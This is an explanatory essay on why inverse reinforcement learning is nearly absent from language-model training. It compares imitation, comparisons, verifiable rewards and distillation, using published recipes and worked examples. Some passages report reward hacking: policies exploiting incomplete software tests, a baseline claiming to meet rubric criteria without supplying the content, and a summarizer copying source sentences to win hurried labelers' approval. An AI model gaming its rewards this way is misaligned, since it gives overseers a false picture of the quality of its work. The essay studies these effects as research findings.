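# Why inverse reinforcement learning is nearly absent from language-model training

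## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and what do language models use instead?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers a goal from a record of behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, a number that rates how well things are going, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the inverse problem as recovering a reward function from observed optimal behaviour. They saw it as a way to teach a machine a skill by example and to find out what a natural system optimizes.

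Inverse reinforcement learning suits tasks that people can perform but cannot easily score. Driving is the usual example, since almost nobody can write a formula for good driving. Language models raise the same difficulty, because no formula rates an essay or a piece of advice. Their developers have many good responses to learn from, but they rarely infer a reward from them. Instead, they train the model to copy the responses. When they want a reward, they get it from people who compare two responses, from another model that acts as judge, or from a program that checks the answer.

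### Text as a decision process

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or chunks of words. It predicts the next token from the previous ones and repeats this step to produce a whole response (Lambert, 2026, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*). *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes this process as a Markov decision process, the standard formal framework for reinforcement learning. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition rule appends that token to the text to give the next state.

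In their example, the state is "The color of the sky". The model picks "is", and the state becomes "The color of the sky is". It then picks "blue", and generation stops because it has reached its limit of two new tokens. (More often, it stops when the model picks a special end token.) The policy is the language model, seen as a rule that gives each possible next token a probability. If it gives "is" a probability of 0.9 and then "blue" 0.6, the response "is blue" has a probability of 0.54.

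Text generation is an unusually clean decision process because the trainer knows exactly what state each action leads to. A robot that closes its gripper may fail to grasp the cup, but a model that picks "blue" always gets "blue". The trainer can therefore generate as many trial responses as the computing budget allows, without a physical world or an imperfect simulator. However, the decision process is very large. Sun and van der Schaar put the number of possible actions at each step at around a million, and the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length.

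A game of Go ends with a winner, but a finished paragraph comes with no score. Sun and van der Schaar describe language generation as a decision process without a reward function and say that the reward has to come from data. They include mathematics in this, because a rule can compare the model's answer with a stored one, but somebody had to supply the stored answer.

When developers do supply a reward, it usually rates the complete response. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) describes the usual set-up, in which every token earns zero except the last, which earns the score for the whole text. We can therefore treat a response as a single choice from all possible responses. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for a complete response, $\pi(y|x)$ for the probability that the policy produces $y$ given $x$, and $r(x,y)$ for the reward. Most of the mathematics below needs only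 this notation.

So text offers known transitions, plentiful examples of good behaviour and no reward. On paper that is close to an ideal case for IRL.

### Two ways to learn from demonstrations

A demonstration is an example of a good response to a prompt, written by a person or by a stronger model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a policy on demonstrations without using a reward. It adjusts the network to make each token of the demonstration more probable given the prompt and the tokens before it, by maximizing the sum of $\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for all the earlier ones. Roboticists call the same procedure behaviour cloning. SFT has the same objective as pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, but uses a smaller and better chosen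 dataset.

IRL takes the same demonstrations and produces a reward, usually along with a policy trained on that reward. It also needs a way to find out what behaviour a candidate reward would lead to, because a candidate is good if optimizing it reproduces what the demonstrator did.

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applies the method to twelve weeks of GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles. It models the road network as a decision process with more than 300,000 road segments as its states, and describes every route by 22 counts, such as miles of interstate or the number of hard left turns. The algorithm searches for the weight on each count that best explains the routes the drivers took. The resulting weights in effect convert every kind of road and turn into seconds, with a fixed 1.4 seconds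 added for each extra segment. On 7,403 trips held back from training, the predicted routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the real ones, a moderate gain over the 72.4% achieved by simply picking the fastest route. The weights can also be used to predict routes between places that no driver in the data had connected.

Drivers are not perfect optimizers, and Ziebart and colleagues built this into their model. In maximum-entropy IRL, the form they introduced, a route with a higher reward is exponentially more likely, and two routes with equal rewards are equally likely:

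$$P(\text{route}) = \frac{e^{\text{reward(route)}}}{Z}$$

Here $Z$ is the sum of $e^{\text{reward}}$ over all routes, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Poor routes are then less likely but still possible, so a driver who sometimes takes one doesn't contradict the model. Ng and Russell had already pointed out that many rewards fit the same behaviour, including one that is zero everywhere and makes every route optimal. This problem remains in some form.

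The term IRL is also used more loosely. Sun and van der Schaar count inferring a reward from any human data, including comparisons, as IRL, and *Beyond Imitation* (2025) argues that SFT is already an implicit form of it. IRL in this loose sense is everywhere in language-model training, but IRL in the narrow sense of inferring a reward from demonstrations is nearly absent.

### Rewards from comparisons and from checkers

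A comparison is a judgement that one of two responses to the same prompt is better. Turning such judgements into a reward takes an assumption about how people judge, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry rule:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a probability. If two responses have the same reward, the judge picks each one half the time. If one response's reward is higher by 1, the judge picks it 73% of the time, and as the gap widens the choice becomes nearly certain. Only the gap matters, so adding 5 to every reward for a given prompt changes no prediction.

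A comparison reward model is a network fitted to data through this rule. It is trained on triples of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. Engineers usually build it from a language model by adding a final layer that outputs a single score $r(x,y)$ instead of a probability for every token. Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible by minimizing the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. Although the network trains on pairs, Xiao and Zhu point out that the finished model scores each response on its own. It can therefore rate text that nobody has compared with anything.

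Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses that scorer to train a new policy from human comparisons and a starting model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the standard pipeline. Developers first run SFT. They then sample pairs of responses from the SFT model, ask people which is better and fit a reward model to the choices. Finally, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more likely.

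The last stage includes a brake. A reward model is reliable only for text that resembles its training data, and a policy that chases the score without limit will drift into text where the score means little. Developers therefore penalize drift from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT model, and the policy maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

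The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It is the average of $\log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x))$ over the policy's responses, and it equals zero only if the two policies agree. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

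This trade-off has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ gives each response its probability under the reference policy, multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the response's reward, and divided by $Z(x)$. The constant $Z(x)$ is the sum of these products over all possible responses, so the probabilities add up to one. This policy is optimal because the objective equals $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is never positive and is zero exactly when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. The reward dominates when $\beta$ is small, and the policy stays closer to the reference as $\beta$ grows. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ by summing over every possible text, so RLHF approximates the solution by sampling.

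The formula has the same form as the one for taxi routes, and the two are identical when $\beta = 1$ and the reference policy assigns equal probability to all responses.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains a policy from the same comparisons and reference policy as RLHF. It uses the exact solution to RLHF's objective to express the reward in terms of the policy, so it needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Instead, it trains the policy as a classifier, adjusting its probabilities to agree with the judges' choices.

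Some tasks can be checked without a judge. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a policy on prompts that each come with a checking program. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training language models after pre-training. Its checkers covered about 15,000 mathematics problems with known answers and about 15,000 instructions with constraints that a program can test. A response earned 10 points if it passed and nothing if it failed, and the objective kept the drift penalty from RLHF. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school word problems, RLVR raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 84.3% to 87.6%, while the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%, which the team thought was close to the ceiling. Using the checker alone worked better than adding a reward model's score to its result.

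RLVR works only on tasks that have a robust checker. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) lists creative writing and open-ended dialogue as tasks that have none. The survey also claims that a verifiable reward removes the risk of a policy gaming its score, but then warns that a policy will exploit whatever an incomplete set of software tests leaves uncovered. The warning is more accurate, since real test suites are rarely complete.

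### Three responses, worked through

To see how these methods differ, suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so the reference policy produces the worst response most often. Let $\beta$ be 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward $r$ | $e^{r}$ | Probability × $e^{r}$ | Best policy |
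|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 7.39 | 1.48 | 0.53 |
| Sum | 1.0 | | | 2.79 | 1.00 |

The best policy still produces A about 18% of the time because of the drift penalty. A policy that always produced C would have a reward of 2 and a penalty of 1.61, for a net of 0.39. The reference policy has a reward of 0.7 and no penalty. The policy in the last column has a reward of 1.35 and a penalty of 0.32, for a net of 1.03, and no other mixture does better. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.5 reduces the penalty for a given amount of drift, and the best policy then produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80.

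Suppose that a demonstrator behaves exactly like the best policy at $\beta = 1$ and writes 1,000 responses, of which 179 are A, 292 are B and 529 are C. SFT on this data, with a flexible enough network, gives these responses probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. The trained model copies the demonstrator perfectly and is a large improvement on the reference policy, but its probabilities reflect only how often the demonstrator wrote A, not whether A is bad. If the demonstrator had written A out of habit or haste, SFT would have copied that too.

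Maximum-entropy IRL starts from the same 1,000 responses. If the algorithm also has the reference probabilities and the value of $\beta$, it recovers rewards of 0, 1 and 2, or the same numbers with a constant added. It needs this extra information because behaviour alone, even optimal behaviour observed perfectly, does not identify the reward, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch write in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. Once recovered, the reward has uses that the copied policy lacks. A developer can lower $\beta$ to 0.5 and train again, which raises C to 80%, compared with the demonstrator's 53%. The reward can also filter responses without further training, a use that Sun and van der Schaar stress. If the developer draws four responses from the original reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score, that response is C 59% of the time.

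A reward model trained on comparisons needs no demonstrator. Of 1,000 pairs drawn from the reference policy, about 380 contain the same response twice and give no information about quality. About 300 of the rest compare A with B, 200 compare A with C, and 120 compare B with C. Judges who follow the Bradley-Terry rule choose C over A about 88% of the time, since $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$, or in 176 of the 200 pairs. They choose B over A in about 219 of 300 pairs, and C over B in about 88 of 120. Fitting the rule to these counts gives reward gaps of very nearly 1, 2 and 1, so the reward model also ends at 0, 1 and 2 up to a constant. Rafailov and colleagues prove that such a constant changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. Every response in this data came from a policy that produces the worst answer half the time, and the information about quality came entirely from the judges.

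If the optimization works perfectly, RLHF on that reward model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, and DPO reaches the same policy directly from the comparisons. RLVR reaches a different policy. Suppose a checker accepts C and rejects A and B. With 1 point for a pass, the best policy's probabilities are 0.37, 0.22 and 0.40. With the 10 points that *Tulu 3* awarded, and $\beta$ still at 1, C's probability exceeds 99.9%. In both cases, A and B keep the reference policy's ratio of five to three, because a checker that gives both zero provides no information about which wrong answer is better.

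## How absent is it from language-model training?

Researchers have tried IRL on language models. Between 2024 and 2026, several groups published experiments in which a language model trains on a reward inferred from demonstrations. However, none of the open production recipes described below runs IRL. Whether any production reward comes from demonstrations is harder to judge. None of these recipes fits a reward model to demonstrations, but one way of building comparisons comes close enough that the answer depends on what counts as deriving a reward from demonstrations.

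### What open recipes do with demonstrations

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) is one of the fullest public accounts of a recent training recipe. It describes how the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, built Olmo 3 Think, a pair of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters that write out their reasoning before they answer. The laboratory releases the data, code and checkpoints for every stage of its Olmo models.

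Post-training begins with SFT on about 2.3 million examples. The prompts come mostly from open datasets, and two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, generated most of the responses. For some coding and instruction-following prompts, the team kept only the responses that passed a checker. DPO follows, on 200,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The last stage is reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts. Programs check the mathematics answers, run the code against tests and verify that responses meet the constraints in the instructions. For general chat, a fixed language model (Qwen3 32B) scores each response between 0 and 1. The team left out the drift penalty at this stage, which they call common practice, and saw no instability as a result.

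On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 66.2% after SFT, 70.7% after DPO and 72.5% after reinforcement learning. Running reinforcement learning about three times as long raised the score to 78.1%. No stage estimates a reward from the 2.3 million demonstrations.

DeepSeek-R1 was trained in a different sequence, which Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a guide to the research behind its TRL training library, summarizes in four steps. DeepSeek first ran SFT on a small set of long worked solutions. It then applied large-scale reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, plus a reward for not mixing languages. Next, it sampled 600,000 reasoning responses from the resulting model, added 200,000 general ones and ran SFT again. A final round of reinforcement learning trained the model towards human preferences for helpful and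 harmless responses. Most of the demonstrations in the second round of SFT therefore came from a model already trained on a reward. IRL works in the opposite direction, inferring a reward from demonstrations. Applied to R1's mathematics solutions, it would presumably mostly recover a rule that DeepSeek had already written down.

Other open recipes use fewer stages. Ettinger and colleagues note that the teams behind OpenThinker3 and s1, two open reasoning models, used only SFT, and that SmolLM3's developers added DPO but no reinforcement learning. They also believe that the smaller Qwen 3 models lead on knowledge tests because of distillation (training on the outputs of Qwen's largest model).

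The institute's earlier recipes, Tulu 3 and OLMo 2, had the same three stages as Olmo 3. Both used a language model to rank responses from a varied pool of models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 needed no reward model for its RLVR stage because the team had switched to GRPO, an algorithm that scores each response relative to others sampled for the same prompt.

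| Recipe | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Reward in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 (2024) | SFT | DPO on pairs ranked by a language model | Programs that check mathematics and instructions |
| OLMo 2 (2025) | SFT | DPO on pairs ranked by a language model | Programs that check mathematics |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | SFT on a small set, then on 800,000 responses, mostly its own | Human preferences, in the final stage | Rules, a reward for not mixing languages, then preferences |
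| OpenThinker3 and s1 (2025) | SFT | None | None |
| SmolLM3 (2025) | SFT | DPO | None |
| Olmo 3 Think (2025) | SFT on 2.3 million examples | DPO on pairs from a strong and a weak model | Programs and a language-model judge |
| Olmo 3 Instruct (2025) | SFT, including examples of function calling | DPO on strong–weak pairs and on judged pairs | Programs and a language-model judge |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero (2025) | None in post-training | None | Programs, with a judge for general chat |

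### Demonstrations inside the reward

Some of these rewards do use demonstrations. About 7,000 of the chat prompts in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning come from the Tulu 3 SFT dataset, whose responses are demonstrations. The team used GPT-4.1 to rewrite these examples and extract a reference answer from each. They then dropped prompts where eight responses sampled from a small model had, on average, very low or very high overlap with the reference. During training, the judge scores the policy's response by comparing it with the reference.

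This makes a demonstration part of a reward instead of a text to copy. But the judge's parameters stay fixed, and each reference helps score responses to only one prompt. An inferred reward would generalize to new prompts, as the taxi-route weights did to new trips.

For most of its coding datasets, the Olmo team used a language model to rewrite each problem, write a solution and generate test cases. They ran the tests on the solution, discarded the problem unless the solution passed more than 80% of them, and deleted the tests it failed. The sample solution therefore gets full marks under the resulting reward, which looks like a crude version of IRL's requirement that the demonstrated behaviour be optimal. The reward also has the weakness that Ng and Russell identified, because a useless test that every program passes would survive the filter. Unlike in IRL, though, the candidate tests come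 from a language model's interpretation of the problem, and the team used the solution only to remove some of them.

The closest approach to IRL is in the DPO stage. Ettinger and colleagues first used responses by Qwen3 32B for more SFT, and the average score of a 7-billion-parameter development model over ten benchmarks fell from 70.3 to 64.5. They suspect that the new responses were weaker than the ones the model had already trained on. They then paired each response with one from Qwen3 0.6B, a much weaker model, and ran DPO on the pairs. The average rose to 72.9. Nobody judged the pairs, because the method always treats the bigger model's response as the better one, an idea the team takes from earlier work on "delta learning".

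A short calculation shows what reward such pairs imply. Let $S(y)$ be the probability that the strong model writes response $y$ to a given prompt, and $W(y)$ the probability that the weak model does. If a pair contains one response from each, the chance that $y_1$ is the strong model's is

$$\frac{S(y_1)\,W(y_2)}{S(y_1)\,W(y_2)+S(y_2)\,W(y_1)}=\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{S(y_1)}{W(y_1)}-\log\frac{S(y_2)}{W(y_2)}\right)$$

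This is the Bradley-Terry rule with a reward of $r(y)=\log\,(S(y)/W(y))$, up to a constant. Maximum-entropy IRL on the strong model's responses, with $\beta=1$, would give $\log\,(S(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$. The two rewards differ only in the denominator, which is the weak model's probability in delta learning and the reference policy's in IRL.

The choice of denominator matters. Take the three responses A, B and C from before, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a strong model that produces them with probabilities 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. Suppose that the weak model's probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With $\beta=1$, the best policy for the delta reward gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.08, 0.27 and 0.65. It picks C more often than the strong model does, because the reward favours whatever distinguishes the strong model from the weak one and the reference policy already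 starts out better than the weak one. That may be part of why DPO on these pairs helped when copying the same responses did harm. (Real DPO runs stop well before this optimum. The Olmo team found early stopping important.)

Olmo 3 is a production example of a reward learned from demonstrations if one counts any reward that demonstrations imply. In its DPO training data, every preferred response is a demonstration by a stronger model, labelled as preferred only because of which model wrote it. But the weaker model that supplies the rejected responses never changes, whereas IRL usually updates its reward as the policy improves. DPO also leaves no separate reward model that a developer could reuse.

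### Distillation and rubrics

Two newer techniques also draw on a demonstrator, or on knowledge of what a good response contains, without inferring a reward.

In on-policy distillation, the model in training (the student) writes a response, and a stronger teacher model computes next-token probabilities at each position in it. The student then shifts its probabilities towards the teacher's. This corrects the student in situations that its own choices lead to, whereas SFT trains it only on prefixes that the demonstrator wrote. IRL has the same advantage over SFT, because it also trains on the policy's own responses.

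Sun and van der Schaar separate imitation from IRL by whether the method learns a reward, and on that test distillation is imitation. The mathematics shows why it has no need to learn one. Write $T(y|x)$ for the teacher's probability of a response. If the student minimizes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,T)$ over whole responses, it maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log T(y|x)] + H(\pi)$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how varied its responses are. This is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with $\log T(y|x)$ as the reward. IRL would have to estimate that quantity from samples of the teacher's text, but distillation can read it directly from the teacher. It follows that IRL has most to offer where the demonstrator's probabilities are unavailable, as with a human writer or a commercial model that returns only text.

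A rubric is a list of explicit criteria for a response, such as the facts that a good answer to a medical question must mention. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a judge scores the finished response against the list and the policy trains on the score. People or models write the reward down as criteria, whereas IRL would try to infer it from examples. *OPD Before RL* (2026) combines rubrics with distillation. Only the teacher sees the rubric, and the student learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on text the student generates. The student then trains with reinforcement learning on the rubric score.

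On three benchmarks of health and science questions, this sequence scored higher than every other method in the comparison. On one benchmark, a baseline that ran SFT before reinforcement learning increasingly earned high rewards by claiming to satisfy the rubric without supplying the content. The two-stage method showed only limited signs of this. The result shows that a written reward can be gamed even when its criteria are explicit, but because the comparison concerned the order of training stages, it doesn't show whether a reward inferred from demonstrations would have done better.

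### What an open library offers

Many developers post-train models with a library instead of writing their own algorithms. TRL is among the most widely used, with 3 million downloads a month according to Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0*. Other projects with thousands of users, such as Unsloth and Axolotl, build directly on TRL.

None of the 16 trainers listed in Hugging Face's *TRL* documentation as of June 2026 learns a reward from demonstrations or trains a discriminator against the policy. Six train a policy on its own responses, six train on a fixed dataset, and two do distillation. The other two fit reward models, RewardTrainer from comparisons and PRMTrainer from labels on the individual steps of a solution.

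Hugging Face's later *TRL documentation* adds more distillation. In one example, a single student learns from separate teachers for mathematics and code. In another version, the teacher runs on its own server and sends only its probabilities for a limited set of likely tokens, which reduces traffic between the machines.

Inverse reinforcement learning also appears to be rare in the research that TRL implements. Most of the *Paper Index* entries on GRPO change how the policy updates in response to a reward and take the reward itself as given. The entries that do concern the reward usually use a hand-written formula, such as one that gives correct answers a higher reward when they are short, or one that penalizes repeated phrases. Even dynamic fine-tuning, a variant of SFT that its inventors derived from reinforcement learning, only changes how much each token counts in the copying objective.

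A user could still do IRL with TRL, because GRPOTrainer accepts any reward function, including one fitted to demonstrations elsewhere. The user would have to write the code that fits the reward and refits it as the policy changes. TRL's list of trainers also leaves out other training software. Teams that train larger models often use verl or OpenRLHF, which have their own trainers, and the Allen Institute wrote its own code for Olmo 3.

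### What silence can prove

The evidence that inverse reinforcement learning is absent is strongest for Olmo 3, because anyone can inspect its data and training code. It is weaker for open-weight models, whose developers release the finished network and often a technical report, but not the full training data. Ettinger and colleagues complain that the leading open work on RLVR starts from models with undisclosed pre-training data, and this secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to verify a training recipe.

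There is little public evidence about whether closed laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use IRL. They publish evaluations and safety documents in some detail, but few specifics about the rewards they train on. A laboratory with a large archive of expert work could fit a reward to it, and outsiders would have no reliable way to tell from the finished model. There is therefore much stronger evidence that no published recipe uses IRL than that nobody uses it in production.

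## Why did comparisons become the source of the reward?

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used comparisons to train agents in video games and simulated robotics in 2017, and the method later spread to language models. Two arguments favour comparisons over demonstrations. The first is that they tend to cost less to collect, because people can usually pick the better of two responses faster than they can write a good one. The second is that people can recognize work they couldn't produce themselves, so a policy trained on their judgements might become better than anything they could demonstrate. Writers often merge these arguments, but either can hold without the other. Comparisons might cost more than demonstrations and still be the only way to surpass the demonstrator, or cost less and still produce a policy no better than a good imitator.

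### Video games and simulated robots

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train agents on goals that nobody could write down as a formula. They wrote that, given demonstrations, one can extract a reward with IRL and train on it, or simply clone the behaviour. Neither works directly, they argued, when people find the behaviour hard to demonstrate, as with a robot that has many joints and a very non-human body. They wanted a method that non-experts could use for tasks where a person can recognize the right behaviour but not demonstrate it.

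Their system showed a person two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. It fitted a reward model to the answers with the Bradley-Terry rule, trained the policy on that reward, and drew new clips from the improved policy. Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds to answer an average query. With 700 answers per task, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning with the true reward on eight simulated robotics tasks. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 answers each, were more mixed. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, which have no obvious reward formula, using 900 queries and less than an hour of their own time.

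People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. Christiano and colleagues put the reduction in feedback at roughly a factor of a thousand, compared with having a person rate everything the agent does. They did not compare their method with learning from demonstrations, and their experiments had no imitation or IRL baseline. Still, the reduction soon became part of the standard description of the method. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, a 2019 survey, describes learning from preferences as having the same goal as IRL, learning a hidden human reward, but using a different source of data, and credits it with drastically reducing human effort.

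The 2018 follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues), used demonstrations as well as comparisons. It gives two arguments against relying on demonstrations alone. A person must know how to do a task to demonstrate it, but only needs to assess the outcome to judge it, and a policy that imitates a person cannot perform significantly better than that person. The paper also lists two problems with comparisons. An agent that explores at random produces clips too similar to be worth comparing, and comparisons provide only a few hundred bits of information per hour of a person's time. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. At 3 to 5 seconds per answer, a person can give 720 to 1,200 answers an hour, and each carries at most one bit, or less if it is predictable, as many are.

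Ibarz and colleagues' agents first imitated an expert player and then trained on a reward model fitted to comparisons. In most runs, a program replaced the judge and made the comparisons using the game's real score. In some runs, the system also paired a clip of the expert with a clip of the early agent and automatically labelled the expert's clip as better. Ibarz and colleagues note that this labelling is closely related to adversarial imitation, a form of IRL in which a classifier learns to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the policy's, and the policy earns reward when the classifier labels its behaviour as the demonstrator's.

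With demonstrations and about 1,000 comparisons, the agents beat pure imitation in seven of nine games. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where an agent must explore for a long time before it scores, comparisons alone produced no progress. The automatic labels helped in those two games and in Hero, which also requires exploration. They hurt performance in Breakout, where the expert had missed the strategy of tunnelling behind the wall. In Pong and Enduro, the agents ended up better than humans.

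Demonstrations led the agents to situations they would not have found on their own, and comparisons let them outperform the expert. The 2018 design could include an IRL component, but the language-model work that followed dropped it.

### From games to text

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Labelers chose the best of four continuations, which gave more information for each prompt they read. On two style tasks, one of which was continuing a story in a "positive and happy" way, 5,000 of these choices were enough for labelers to prefer the trained model's continuations to the original model's in 86% to 88% of cases. No demonstrations had been collected for these tasks, and comparisons could define them with little labeling effort.

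For summarization, by contrast, demonstrations were plentiful. Reddit users often end a long post with a short summary marked "TL;DR", and the news articles in the CNN/Daily Mail dataset come with reference summaries. Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 human choices among summaries for each dataset. Labelers then preferred the trained model's summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles.

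Labelers preferred the trained model's summaries to the human-written ones, but the researchers called the result worrisome because the model had learned to copy. It lifted whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. Copying the first three sentences of the source beat the human summaries by even wider margins (97% on Reddit and 89% on news), and it beat the trained model too. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and a labeler in a hurry can check a copied sentence quickly. The policy had surpassed its human demonstrators in the labelers' comparisons, but not by the standard its designers held.

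Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, fixed much of this by training the labelers, answering their questions in a shared chat room and monitoring how often they agreed with the researchers. Labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than researchers agreed with each other (73%). The team then fitted a reward model to 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries.

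In "Learning to summarize from human feedback", people compared summaries of Reddit posts with the ones the posters had written. They preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy, trained with a reward learned from human comparisons, 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size that was trained only to copy the posters' summaries. They preferred those of a 6.7-billion-parameter policy, also trained with a learned reward, about 65% of the time after a correction for its longer summaries. When labelers rated summaries from 1 to 7, they gave a 7 to 45% of the larger policy's summaries, 23% of the posters' and 20% of those from a supervised model of the same size.

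This is good evidence that a policy can beat the people who wrote its demonstrations. However, those people were Reddit users adding a line to their own posts. They weren't trying to meet the labelers' criterion of how faithfully a summary conveys the post to somebody who can't read it. Stiennon and colleagues say they couldn't afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations, so their experiment doesn't show whether comparisons beat good demonstrations.

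InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that established the three-stage RLHF pipeline for general instructions, came closer to a fair test. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who supplied both the demonstrations and the rankings under one set of instructions. Evaluators preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time to the SFT baseline, which had learned only from the demonstrations. This is a clear gain over imitation, but weaker evidence that InstructGPT surpassed the contractors, because the evaluation compared it with another model and not with them. InstructGPT had also been trained on much more human data than the baseline.

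*Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, also from 2022, did compare InstructGPT with people, and evaluators preferred InstructGPT's summaries to human-written ones only 35% of the time. A model fine-tuned on summaries revised using just 100 samples of written feedback was preferred 51% of the time, about level with the human writers. Only about 4% of the prompts in InstructGPT's comparison data asked for summaries, so this doesn't contradict the Reddit result. But it does suggest that how easily a policy surpasses humans depends a lot on who wrote the references and how much relevant training the policy had.

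Paul Christiano co-wrote the papers of 2017, 2019, 2020 and 2022, and each of the later three built on the one before. The papers' baselines were untrained models, supervised models and simple copying rules. The field adopted comparisons because the papers showed that they improve on copying, but nobody in this line of work had tested them on text against IRL, which infers a reward from demonstrations.

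### What a comparison costs

Christiano and colleagues estimated that labeling 5,000 comparisons for their Atari experiments took about five hours, or $36 at the American minimum wage, which is less than a cent per comparison. The computing for one run cost about $25.

Comparisons of text cost far more. Stiennon and colleagues report that their training set took thousands of labeler hours. Even 2,000 hours would come to almost two minutes per comparison, or 22 cents at the same wage, about thirty times the Atari price. Comparisons took this long partly because labelers wrote down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the post. The summaries were at most 48 tokens long, a sentence or two, so a labeler could perhaps have written one in the time it took to compare two. The posters' summaries were free, so comparisons were the more expensive option in the best-controlled of these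 experiments.

The longer the responses, the more time a labeler saves by comparing two of them instead of writing one. An adult reads roughly 240 words a minute and types about 40. Typing a 300-word answer therefore takes seven and a half minutes, not counting time to think, while reading two such answers takes two and a half. But InstructGPT's labelers ranked between four and nine responses per prompt. Reading four 300-word answers takes five minutes and reading nine takes more than eleven, so a long ranking can take longer than writing a demonstration.

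Ranking four responses to a prompt yields 6 pairs and ranking nine yields 36, so the 33,000 ranked prompts behind InstructGPT's reward model imply between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. The pairs from one ranking aren't independent, so they carry less information than their number suggests. A full ranking of nine responses has about 363,000 possible outcomes and so carries at most about 18 bits, compared with up to 36 bits for 36 independent comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues saw this effect in training when they shuffled the pairs together as if they were independent and the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They got better results by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

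| Project | Demonstrations | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Robots and Atari (2017) | None | 700 per robotics task, 5,500 per game |
| Atari with demonstrations (2018) | A few episodes per game from one expert | Up to 6,800 per game |
| GPT-2 summaries (2019) | Existing summaries, for the supervised models | 60,000 per dataset, each a choice among four |
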